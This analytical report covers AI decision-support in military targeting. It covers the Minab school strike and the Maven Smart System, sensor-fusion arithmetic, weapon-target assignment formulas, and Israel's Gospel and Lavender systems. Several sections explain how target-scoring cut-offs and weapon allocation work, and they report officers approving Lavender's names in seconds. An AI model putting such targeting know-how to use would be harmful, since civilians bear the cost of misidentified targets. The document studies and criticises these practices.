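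An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, and the remarks never reached the people who planned the strike. The planners put the site into the Maven Smart System with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. The US command for the Middle East had also cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site before the launch. The planners were also short of time, in a campaign that hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours.

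Three sources told CNN of a more direct warning, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. They said senior commanders disregarded notices in the database that the intelligence on targets in Iran was very old. This doesn't contradict Bloomberg's account, because the analyst's remarks were about changes at the site, while the notices were about the age of the records. If both accounts are right, the planners lacked the best evidence about the school but still had a reason to recheck the target.

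A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, told Bloomberg that there was no evidence that the software was at fault, and that the company is not responsible for the data put into it or for looking for gaps in the intelligence. People familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data.

The Pentagon has published no findings. Members of Congress demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike, but Shalev reports that the American commander for the region acknowledged in May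 that the Pentagon's inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile.

In September, the United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. In a passage that Torpey quotes, they found that American forces had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, a failure that "went beyond mere negligence". In March, the International Commission of Jurists (2026), an organisation of judges and lawyers, had already condemned the attack as unlawful.

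These accounts describe a false record that passed through Maven and came out as a recommendation. None of them suggests that image-recognition software mistook the school for a barracks. Staff working by hand from the same database could have made the same mistake. Maven may have made it more likely by cutting hours of work on the target list to minutes, and by giving some users the impression that the software had checked the records. The public evidence does not show how much either effect mattered, or why Maven recommended the site.

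A person probably approved the Minab strike. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed so, though this was not an official finding (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). If he is right, the strike supports the weak claim about human control, that people still approve attacks but decide less, and not the strong claim that the approval step disappears.

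### Bias in who looks like a threat

Tanks and uniformed soldiers are visibly military, but many fighters in recent wars have worn no uniform. Software that looks for such fighters has to rely on behaviour and associations, as Israel's Lavender did when it scored people in Gaza. Bruun and Bo argue that the choice of signs can put some groups of civilians at much greater risk than others. In one of their examples, a system's designers assume that prepaid phone cards indicate an enemy, although migrant workers also use them heavily. In another, a system treats any group of armed men as a target in a place where people carry rifles to hunt or celebrate.

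Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose a district has 1,000 fighters, 10,000 migrant workers and 89,000 other civilians, and that 80% of the fighters, 90% of the migrant workers and 12% of the other civilians use prepaid cards. A program that marks every user of a prepaid card would mark 800 fighters, 9,000 migrant workers and 10,680 other civilians. Fewer than 4% of the people it marked would be fighters. Migrant workers would make up a tenth of the civilians but 46% of those wrongly marked. A real system would combine many signs, which should reduce the errors, but the imbalance would remain if the other signs, such as frequent changes of address, were also common among migrant workers.

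Bias can also cause a program to undercount civilians. A program that estimates how many people are near a target may miss wheelchair users if its training images include few of them. The commander would then weigh the attack against too low an estimate of civilian harm. Bruun and Bo recommend training data that better represent the local population, but point out that collecting such data can mean more surveillance of that population. Their findings, which draw on expert interviews and a workshop, show how bias could cause harm but don't measure how often it has.

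### Human error and better sensing

People misjudge status too. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor notes that investigators blamed the errors of an overwhelmed crew. Bruun and Bo write that bias is an old problem in armed forces, but they expect AI to make it worse by spreading errors faster and making them harder to see.

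Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". Lewis thinks that AI that only copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors, and that whether anyone checks the results matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. Minab fits this account well, because the false assumption there predated the war by years.

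Better sensing could show that some of these assumptions are wrong. A program that compared old database entries with recent satellite images might have flagged the football pitch and the playground at Minab. Assaad and Dorsey, who criticise current practice, accept that AI could reduce harm if armed forces constrained it properly. After the strike, Palantir added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies.

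A search for civilians needs a lower threshold than a search for targets, because missing a civilian is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. An army therefore cannot assume a detector tuned to find weapons will also protect the people around them. Lewis says armed forces rarely ask for tools designed to prevent civilian harm.

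## Sensor fusion and the common operating picture

Staffs rarely rely on one sensor. The same missile launcher may appear in a radar image, a drone's video and an intercepted radio message, and the three reports will differ in time, place and wording. Sensor fusion combines these reports into one estimate. It can remove most of the false alarms that a single detector produces, but it can also make one mistake look like agreement between several sources.

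### The levels of fusion

Engineers usually sort the work with a model that experts advising the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), an American defence research body, drew up in the late 1980s. A later version has five levels:

| Level | What it estimates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Signals and features | A cluster of bright pixels stands out from the radar noise |
| 1 | Single objects | A missile launcher is on the road east of a bridge |
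| 2 | Situations, meaning relations between objects | The launcher, a radar and two supply lorries form a battery |
| 3 | Outcomes | The battery may fire at the bridge tonight |
| 4 | The fusion system itself | One drone's camera points a degree too far left |

The levels need not run in order. In *Evolution of the JDL Model*, Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues (2023) write of the original scheme, "We made it up", and note that machine learning may infer a situation directly from raw measurements. Information can also flow from higher levels to lower ones. For example, a blurred vehicle is more likely to be a launcher if it is parked beside a missile radar than if it is parked outside a dairy.

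### From separate reports to one track

Suppose a radar aircraft and a drone both report a large vehicle on the same road, the drone 30 seconds after the radar. At 36 kilometres per hour the vehicle covers 300 metres in that time, so the software has to move the older position forward before comparing the two. It also has to convert both reports to the same map coordinates. If the drone's camera points one degree off, a vehicle five kilometres away will appear 87 metres from its true position. More reports from the same camera will repeat the error, so someone has to calibrate the camera against a surveyed landmark.

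The software then estimates whether the reports concern the same vehicle by comparing the gap between them with the errors it expects. The usual measure of error is variance, the average squared error. If the variance along the road is 100 square metres for the radar and 25 for the drone, their typical errors are 10 and 5 metres. If the errors are independent, the variances add, so the gap between two reports of one vehicle has a variance of 125 square metres and is typically about 11 metres. A gap of 15 metres is therefore consistent with one vehicle, while a gap of 60 metres probably means there are two.

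In a convoy with 20 metres between lorries, this test can't determine which report belongs to which track. The software may choose the nearest match, or keep several possible pairings open until more reports arrive. A wrong pairing can do more harm than an inaccurate position. If a launcher passes a milk lorry at a crossroads and the software swaps their tracks, the milk lorry drives on with the launcher's label. An officer who checks the track's history will find a clear picture of the launcher, taken before the crossroads, which appears to confirm the label.

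Once the software has paired two reports, it averages them, giving more weight to the more accurate one. Each weight is proportional to 1 divided by the report's variance. If the variance is 100 square metres for the radar and 25 for the drone, these values are 0.01 and 0.04, so the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. If the radar puts the vehicle 190 metres from the bridge and the drone puts it at 200, the fused estimate is 0.2 × 190 + 0.8 × 200 = 198 metres. Its variance is 1 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 20 square metres, slightly lower than the drone's.

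This estimate becomes part of a track, the record of one object's identity, position and movement over time. The uncertainty grows between reports because the vehicle may brake or turn off. Suppose the variance rises from 20 to 100 square metres before the drone's next report. The software then combines its prediction with the new report, whose variance is 25, and the variance returns to 20. The standard tracking method, the Kalman filter, repeats this cycle of prediction and correction. If the drone leaves, only the prediction remains, and after ten minutes at the same speed the vehicle could be six kilometres away.

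### Identity and intent

To identify an object, the software can use Bayes' rule, which updates the odds of a hypothesis as evidence arrives. The detector in the earlier example flags 95% of launchers and 2% of harmless objects, in an area where 50 of 10,000 objects are launchers. Before any alert, the odds that an object is a launcher are 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199. An alert is 47.5 times as likely for a launcher as for a harmless object (0.95 / 0.02), so it multiplies the odds by 47.5. The odds become 47.5 to 199, which is the same 19% probability as before.

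If a second, independent sensor of the same accuracy also raises an alert, the odds that the object is a launcher rise by another factor of 47.5, to about 11 to 1, or a 92% chance. Of the 199 harmless objects that the first sensor marked, the second would mark only about four. But requiring both alerts would increase the number of missed launchers from two or three to about five of the 50.

A second look that produces no alert lowers the chance from 19% to about 1%. If sensors forward only their alerts, the fusion software never receives this evidence, and the chance it calculates can only rise.

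Intent is much harder to estimate. Steinberg notes in *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* that Level 3 was originally named threat assessment. It depends on conclusions from the levels below. Suppose there is a 92% chance that the vehicle is a launcher, an 80% chance that such a launcher belongs to an active battery, and a 60% chance that such a battery will fire tonight. The chance that all three are true is only 44%. The 60% estimate is also the hardest to test, because no army has thousands of reliable records of what enemy commanders intended, whereas engineers can photograph a launcher thousands of times.

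### Double counting

The 92% depends on the two alerts being independent. Suppose instead that a brigade analyst copies a drone's alert into a summary, and that both reach the fusion software. If the software treats them as separate evidence, it will display 92%, although the chance is still 19%.

| What reaches the software | Chance displayed | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| One alert | 19% | 19% |
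| Alerts from two independent sensors | 92% | 92% |
| The same alert twice | 92% | 19% |
| The same alert three times | 99.8% | 19% |
| Alerts from two sensors that confuse the same lorries with launchers | 92% | 31% |

The last row involves no copying, but the second sensor is assumed to mark half of the harmless objects that misled the first, instead of 2%. A lorry loaded with long pipes, or a decoy that an enemy has built for the purpose, might mislead both a radar and a camera.

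Duplicate reports are easiest to catch if each original observation keeps the same identification number wherever it is sent, because the software can then ignore numbers it has already counted. This fails when someone retypes a report without the number or when a summary omits its sources.

Stations that exchange conclusions instead of raw reports can divide out the information they share. *Rumor-robust Decentralized Gaussian Process Learning, Fusion, and Planning* (2020), which concerns networks of moving sensors, gives the general rule. For the launcher it amounts to:

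fused odds = (odds at station A × odds at station B) / odds from the shared information

If both stations relied on the same alert, all three terms on the right are 47.5/199, so the result is also 47.5/199, which is the correct probability of 19%. If they relied on independent alerts, they share only the starting odds of 1/199, and the formula gives 92%. The formula is hard to use because it requires knowing what the stations share, and tracking that usually takes a great deal of computation.

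The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that, where possible, stations exchange only the difference between each new measurement and the one they expected. These differences are closer to independent than the stations' full estimates, which are based on everything the stations have already received.

When nobody knows how much two position estimates share, engineers can use a cautious method called covariance intersection. It calculates the fused variance P from the two variances P_A and P_B as follows:

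1/P = ω/P_A + (1 − ω)/P_B

Here ω is a number between 0 and 1, usually chosen to make the result as precise as possible. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates, each with a variance of 1. Ordinary fusion would reduce the variance to 0.5, which is unjustified if both estimates contain the same error. Covariance intersection leaves it at 1 for any ω.

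Covariance intersection still helps when each estimate is more accurate in a different direction. Suppose one has a variance of 100 from north to south and 25 from east to west, and the other has the reverse. With equal weights (ω = 0.5), the fused variance is 40 in both directions. Ordinary fusion would give 20, which would be right if the errors were independent. Covariance intersection therefore wastes some information when the sources are independent, but it does not overstate the accuracy of the fused estimate as long as neither source overstates its own.

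The textbook also advises engineers to keep comparing a system's predicted errors with its actual errors. If the software predicts a typical error of 4.5 metres, about two-thirds of its position estimates should be within that distance of the true position. A much smaller share means the engineers have overlooked something, perhaps a shared source or a slow clock. The next sensor report can test a position within seconds, but an identification may not be tested until after an attack, if ever.

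These safeguards do little when information arrives without a record of where it came from. If three staffs have copied an old database entry into their own lists, it may look like three separate sources. Reasoning across the JDL levels can cause similar double counting. Software that labels a blurred vehicle a launcher because it stands in a missile battery must not then count that launcher as further evidence of a battery.

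### From Project Maven to the Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, the best-known system for combining such information on a map, began as a way of analyzing video. The Department of Defense memorandum *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (April 2017) created a team to apply machine learning to drone footage from the campaign against Islamic State. Drones were recording far more than analysts could watch. According to the department, the team concentrated at first on 38 classes of objects. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor.

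The wider system took shape in the army's 18th Airborne Corps during a series of exercises named Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes development in 90-day cycles, with at least 21 software and AI companies taking part. Soldiers tested new versions in exercises that began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. When they noticed that changing weather had made a recognition algorithm less accurate, they worked with the developers to improve it.

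*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), by Mande and Allen for the American research institute CSIS, describes the completed system. The version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has added many since. These sources include drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and documents. Recognition models put yellow boxes around possible targets, and analysts can confirm or correct the labels. A shared map shows friendly forces and civilian populations. Users can also match a target to a weapon and query the data through a language model, so they can view information and act on it from the same screen.

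Officials often say that Maven "fuses" its data, which can mean putting 179 sources on one map for a person to compare or, in the statistical sense, merging them into one estimate. Public accounts mostly describe the map and don't explain how Maven matches reports or prevents double counting. Preventing double counting would be a large task, because 179 sources make 15,931 pairs, and any pair might share information.

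Use of the system has grown quickly. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that a five-year contract worth up to $480 million initially covered five major commands in 2024, and that the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. A Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) said it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September.

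Since 1 October, US Marine Corps units at every level have been able to get Maven Smart System accounts for authorised staff, according to Vincent (2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record, with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. A former senior defence official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) saw a risk in the change. The official said that a platform that shows an operational picture and one that commanders use to direct forces are "two fundamentally different things". With the second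 kind, the official said, an armed force might conduct targeting directly from the system instead of giving people candidate targets to review.

That would be a step towards the strong form of the claim about human control, in which people no longer approve each attack. The official was describing a possibility, and new funding does not by itself remove an approval step. But removing that step would take less engineering once detections, maps and strike orders are in one system.

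### Delta and the European versions of Maven

Ukraine's defence ministry developed its own system, Delta. The ministry's *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine's DELTA* (2026) describes it as a platform for intelligence, planning, managing combat missions and following events on the battlefield. Soldiers can watch those events live on a phone. Baryshnikov reports in *Враг на ладони* ("The Enemy in the Palm of Your Hand") that Daniel Driscoll, the US Army secretary, praised the system at a Senate hearing.

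When front-line units supply the information, the software or its users have to sort out overlapping reports, since two drone crews may film the same burning tank from different sides. This matters even more in Ukraine because drone units earn points for verified kills, and an app named Mission Control feeds into the scheme (Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine seeks god mode with new control app for drone war*). Whoever verifies the kills must determine whether two reports concern one tank or two.

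The German army has tested Delta in drone exercises, according to Safronov (2026), in *Bundeswehr Shows Interest in Ukrainian DELTA Situational Awareness System*. In November, Germany and Ukraine signed a letter of intent under which Germany will use and help develop the system without receiving Ukraine's combat data. Germany will therefore have to supply its own information, and the quality of the map will depend on German sensors and databases. Other countries are waiting for Delta, and the first deliveries should come in 2027, according to Allison (2026), in *Countries on waiting list for Ukraine’s Delta battle system*.

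Other European forces are adopting Maven. *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that Poland signed a contract for it in November. NATO has its own version. An official told AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, that NATO owns the data, keeps it on its own servers and controls every software update.

A country that shares intelligence with NATO can restrict who sees it. Probasco describes a similar feature in the American system, which adjusts what it displays to a user's role and security clearance. Two officers looking at the same common operating picture may therefore see different maps. The restrictions protect secret sources, but they can leave an officer able to see a symbol but not the evidence behind it. If two allies each report a launcher and both hide their sources, the officer cannot tell whether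 they relied on the same satellite image.

### What a map symbol leaves out

A track contains a range of possible positions, several possible identities and a history. A plain symbol on a map keeps one position and one identity:

| What is known | What a plain symbol shows | How a display could show more |
|---|---|---|
| A 92% chance of a launcher, 8% of something else | "Launcher" | Give the chance and the next likeliest label |
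| A position from ten minutes ago | A fixed point | Fade the symbol and draw a growing circle around it |
| One alert that arrived by three routes | A well-supported target | Count original observations and link to each image |
| No sensor has looked at the village since morning | Empty ground | Shade the areas that no sensor has covered recently |

Commanders need to know where civilians are, but a street without civilian symbols on the common operating picture may be either empty or unobserved. An officer who treats an unobserved street as empty may underestimate the harm an attack could do.

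The age of the data matters for buildings as well as vehicles, as the outdated record of the school in Minab showed. If a map uses the same symbol for a ten-year-old record and an image from this morning, officers have to open each one to find its date.

Software can also give a less specific label when the evidence is weak. An object may be 99% certain to be a large vehicle but only 19% certain to be a launcher. An analyst who sees the broader label knows what to investigate without being steered toward an answer. NATO's standard map symbols already show some doubt by using a dashed outline for objects only suspected of being hostile.

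If a map shows every doubt, with 400 overlapping circles and percentages, a commander can't read it and is likely to turn them off. A percentage may also look more reliable than it is, because a recogniser's confidence score may not match its chance of being right. A practical compromise would be to keep the map simple but require anyone who nominates a target to open the evidence first, including its age, its original sources and the next most likely explanation. It is unclear from published accounts how closely Maven or Delta follows this approach.

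### How a shared picture can strengthen human control

Supporters of these systems can argue that people control force better when they can see more. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, estimated that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. In the fuel-yard strike described at the beginning, the officer who gave permission to fire relied on a list eighteen hours old. With a shared map, that officer could open the latest drone video, see the school next door and ask why the lorries were stopping at a hospital.

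Fusion can also make human review more practical. With one detector, the launcher search gives an officer about 246 alerts, of which 47 are right. If a second, independent sensor has to agree, the officer receives about 49, of which 45 are right. The officer then has five times as long for each alert if the total time stays the same.

Mande and Allen go further and write that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour or judgement. However, their performance figures cover speed and staffing, and they do not compare errors before and after Maven. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, caution that even the word "support" assumes a benefit to decision-makers, when some uses appear to diminish their role.

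A shared picture can also weaken the checks people provide on one another. If an analyst, a legal adviser and a commander all approve a target after looking at the same symbol, their approvals may all rest on one drone's alert, and treating them as independent could count the same evidence three times. When staffs used separate systems, comparing them was slow, but a disagreement could expose a mistake. An army could regain some of that independence by giving one reviewer the original images without the software's label and asking what they show.

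## Systems that nominate targets and match them to weapons

A shared map shows officers what is on the battlefield, but they choose what to attack themselves. Some armed forces now use software to make part of that choice. The software scores people and places, lists those with the highest scores and may propose a weapon for each. Officers can refuse any proposal, but they start from the list instead of the evidence.

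### Description, prediction and prescription

Nadibaidze and colleagues group decision-support systems by what they produce. Descriptive systems organise past data, predictive systems estimate what is likely, and prescriptive systems recommend an action. The table applies these types to the fuel yard in the earlier example:

| Type | What the software shows | What the officer still has to work out |
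|---|---|---|
| Description | 31 tanker lorries stopped at the yard this week | What they carry, whether it matters and what to do |
| Prediction | An 80% chance that the yard supplies enemy tanks | Whether to attack, when and how |
| Prescription | Strike the yard tonight with a small missile | Whether to accept |

An officer who sees a count of lorries at a yard may wonder whether they carry water. If the system instead shows "80%", the officer is more likely to wonder whether 80% is enough, and if it proposes a strike, the officer may ask only whether anything is wrong with the proposal. The officer can still ask about water, but has to go back to that question. Even a descriptive system narrows attention a little, because its designers chose to count lorries at the yard and not, say, deliveries to the hospital.

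Israel's Depth of Wisdom was a descriptive system that mapped the tunnels under Gaza. Skynet, a US National Security Agency program, was predictive and scored people in Pakistan by how closely their travel and phone use resembled those of couriers for terrorist organisations. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists Israel's Fire Factory among systems that recommend or select a course of action. Some newer software drafts whole plans.

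Orders can turn a program's prediction into a recommendation without any change to the software. If a program gives a man a score of 85 and the army has told its officers to strike everyone who scores above 80, the score works as a recommendation to kill him.

### How scores become a target list

To build a program that ranks people, engineers first collect examples of known militants and of other people. They choose features that might distinguish the two groups, such as contacts or travel, and a training program calculates how much weight to give each feature. The finished program then scores the whole population, and staff select the people who score above a cut-off.

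A simple version adds up points for each feature to get a total, z, and converts z into a score between 0 and 100 with the formula 100 / (1 + e^(−z)). Suppose everyone starts at −4. Sharing a chat group with a known militant adds 2 points, a recent change of phone adds 1, and a recent change of address adds 1. Someone with none of these features scores 2, someone with only the chat group scores 12, and someone with all three scores 50.

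Suppose that a war drives people from their homes and they lose or swap their phones. The score of a shopkeeper who shares a chat group with a militant cousin rises from 12 to 50, even though the shopkeeper has done nothing military. This is another example of domain shift. The war creates the demand for targets and also makes the scores less reliable.

The cut-off matters as much as the score. The following figures are invented, for a district with 1,000 fighters:

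| Cut-off | Fighters listed | Other people listed | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| 80 | 700 | 80 | 10% |
| 60 | 900 | 900 | 50% |

Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 60 adds 200 fighters and 820 other people to the list, so about four in five of the new names are wrong. An army that had found the list 90% accurate at a cut-off of 80 could not rely on that figure after the change.

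A commander may set the cut-off score directly, or engineers may build it into the program. It can also depend on how many names the staff wants. If the staff wants 100 a day, the cut-off is the hundredth person's score, and it falls as the staff works down the list. The people who label the training examples also affect who is selected, because a program trained to count police officers as militants will give other police officers high scores.

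### Matching weapons to targets

A staff with a list of targets has to divide a limited number of weapons among them. Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. Planners give each target j a value V_j, which stands for how much its destruction would help, and estimate the probability p_ij that weapon i would destroy it. If the weapons succeed or fail independently, a target's chance of survival is the product of the miss probabilities of all the weapons assigned to it. The program looks for the assignment that minimises the expected value of the surviving targets:

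Σ_j V_j × Π_i (1 − p_ij), where the product covers only the weapons assigned to target j.

Suppose a staff has two missiles and two targets, a launcher and a radar. Each missile has a 50% chance of destroying the target it is fired at. The radar is worth 6. The table shows the expected surviving value when the launcher is worth 10 and when it is worth 14.

| Assignment | Launcher worth 10 | Launcher worth 14 |
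|---|---|---|
| One missile at each | 5 + 3 = **8** | 7 + 3 = 10 |
| Both at the launcher | 2.5 + 6 = 8.5 | 3.5 + 6 = **9.5** |
| Both at the radar | 10 + 1.5 = 11.5 | 14 + 1.5 = 15.5 |

If the launcher's value is set at 10, the best plan is to fire one missile at each target. If it is set at 14, the best plan is to fire both missiles at the launcher and none at the radar. The plan changes when the launcher's value passes 12, which is twice the radar's. The person who entered the launcher's value, perhaps weeks earlier, therefore determined whether anyone would attack the radar, and an officer who sees only the recommendation can't tell how close the decision was.

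The best allocation also depends on the hit probability. If each missile has hit probability p, firing both at the launcher is better only if the launcher's value times (1 − p) exceeds the radar's value. If p were 80%, even a launcher worth 14 would get only one missile, because 14 × 0.2 is 2.8, below the radar's value of 6.

A reviewer can easily check by hand every way of assigning two missiles to two targets. With ten of each, there are 10 billion possible assignments, so the reviewer has to trust the program or test a few alternatives.

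In this basic form, the formula leaves out civilian harm. It also gives no reason to hold fire, since any missile with some chance of success lowers the total. Planners can rule out attacks whose expected civilian harm is above a limit, or they can add a penalty for that harm. To set the penalty, someone has to decide how many points of military value a civilian life is worth. If the launcher worth 14 stands near houses and each missile fired at it adds a penalty of 1, firing both at it gives a total of 11.5 and firing one at each target gives 11, so the better plan is again one at each.

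According to Human Rights Watch, American forces in the 2026 war on Iran reportedly used the Maven Smart System, combined with Anthropic's language model Claude, to identify priority targets and help select munitions. Public accounts do not explain how the system compared one target or munition with another.

### Gospel and the target bank

The most detailed evidence on how armies use such lists comes from Gaza. The Israeli military had long kept a "target bank", a list of precise locations to strike in a future war. According to a Washington Post investigation from late 2024, reprinted in the NZ Herald, the bank used to grow slowly. Analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then checked the proposed target. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that analysts had produced 50 new targets a year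 in Gaza, whereas the new software generated 100 a day.

That software, called Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), combines hundreds of predictive algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks for tunnels, rockets and other military sites. One algorithm looked for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried rockets. A former officer said such tools reduced a week's work to 30 minutes. An analyst examines each recommendation, and a senior officer decides whether to add it to the target bank.

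Demand for targets rose sharply after 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, recounts an exchange that the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth published. About 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014.

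In an opinion piece, Ben Daniel argues that AI closed this gap. The timing fits, and the military announced in early November that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. However, the army also widened its definition of a target and relaxed its standards of proof in the same weeks. Both changes would have lengthened even a list compiled by hand, though much more slowly.

### Lavender

Gospel mainly proposes buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender proposes people. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, made Lavender public, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that it scored almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

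In earlier wars, the Israeli military had approved bombing people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and officers built the case against each one individually. After 7 October it approved all members of Hamas's armed wing as targets, whatever their rank. Israel had not routinely tracked the junior ones, and Lavender supplied their names. At its peak, according to one senior officer, Lavender listed 37,000 people.

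About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90% had links to Hamas. The sources said officers then had to treat Lavender's output much like an order and did not have to examine the evidence behind it. For junior targets, they checked only that the person was a man, often by listening to a voice. The senior officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

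This check could catch few of the likely mistakes. The same officer said that most errors came from phones that a militant had given to a son, a brother or another man, who would pass the check as easily as the militant.

If the 10% error rate had held for all 37,000 names, 3,700 would have been wrong. The true figure could be higher. The officer said the cut-off changed all the time and that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", which added police officers and civil defence workers to the targets. The published accounts do not give the cut-off at which the military tested the list. A person who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data had included civil defence workers. If the people who checked the sample used an equally broad definition of Hamas, they would have counted such workers as correctly identified.

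Another program, Where's Daddy?, tracked the listed people and alerted an officer when they entered their family homes. One source described adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on personal initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

Fixed rules also governed the choice of weapon and the number of civilian deaths allowed. Three sources said the military used only unguided bombs against junior targets, to save more expensive ones. It therefore spared those who lived in high-rise buildings, because killing them there would have required a precision bomb. Two sources said officers could accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target. The military approved more than 100 for a few senior commanders. As with the launcher's value in the missile example, someone set these numbers in advance, here for a whole class of people, and they shaped thousands of later attacks.

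### The military's denial and later reporting

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects much of this account. In a reply to the Guardian, it wrote that the "system" was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom it could attack. It denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It said that analysts must examine each target independently, that officers assess the expected civilian harm for each strike, and that most of the munitions it used were precision-guided.

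The denial of any prediction appears to conflict with a 2023 lecture by the head of the military's AI centre. According to Abraham, who obtained a recording and the slides, the officer described software that learned from known militants and rated other Palestinians by their similarity to those militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the officer said, adding that people made the final decisions. The officer did not name Lavender in the lecture, so the denial and the lecture could concern different systems.

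Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, defend the military's procedure. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) reports that they describe such tools as a "very preliminary" step, after which legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers study the recommendations in a target room.

The Washington Post's reporting supports parts of both accounts. It found that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours, far longer than 20 seconds. It also found that the military relaxed its rules for Lavender. Officers had needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a prediction, but at the start of the war the requirement fell to one. In some cases, poorly trained soldiers attacked people with no confirmation. One person said that at certain times officers had to confirm only that the target was male.

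Practice probably varied with the unit, the date and the target's rank. Abraham's sources disagree on the dates. Most said that general approval of Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war, but one said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, and ended mainly to save bombs. If that source is right, the period in which officers could have approved Lavender's names within seconds may have been short. Records of how long each review took and how many names officers refused would settle much of this, but the military has not published them.

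*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, written for the British defence institute RUSI about nine months into the war, shows how the reporting changed expert opinion. Its author had first argued that Gospel played a limited role in targeting, but after the reports on Lavender concluded that Israel had used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

Legal criticism has continued. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, Emelie Andersin argues that checking a target's sex can never satisfy the rule of distinction, even if officers relied on it only occasionally. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak on the German site netzpolitik.org, presents an analysis that found Lavender in breach of humanitarian law. Such findings depend on the insiders' accounts being accurate.

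*NAZA*, a documentary by Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor that won an award in Venice, revived the dispute in September 2026. Its title is the Israeli military's acronym for collateral damage. Ynet's *‘That’s the building I need to strike’* (2026) reports that anonymous military and intelligence personnel in the film describe how they selected targets and the civilian deaths they expected. i24NEWS's *IDF: ‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026) reports a military official's response that targeting has seven stages and that all the film's witnesses had served in the first, without access to the rest.

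The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, also from September, adds that air force operations officers and lawyers take part in the decisions. It reports that strikes were never approved automatically just because expected civilian deaths fell within the limits, and that the air force sometimes diverted missiles in flight when civilians appeared.

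If the official is right about the film's witnesses, they cannot know how often later reviewers rejected a target, but their evidence is still relevant to what those reviewers received. The Washington Post reported that senior commanders were not told whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources, and one former official doubted that the people who wrote the reports always knew. Six later stages offer less protection if none of them checks the original evidence. The official's objection also does not refute the 2024 investigation, because one of Abraham's sources for it reported personally authorising the bombing of hundreds of homes.

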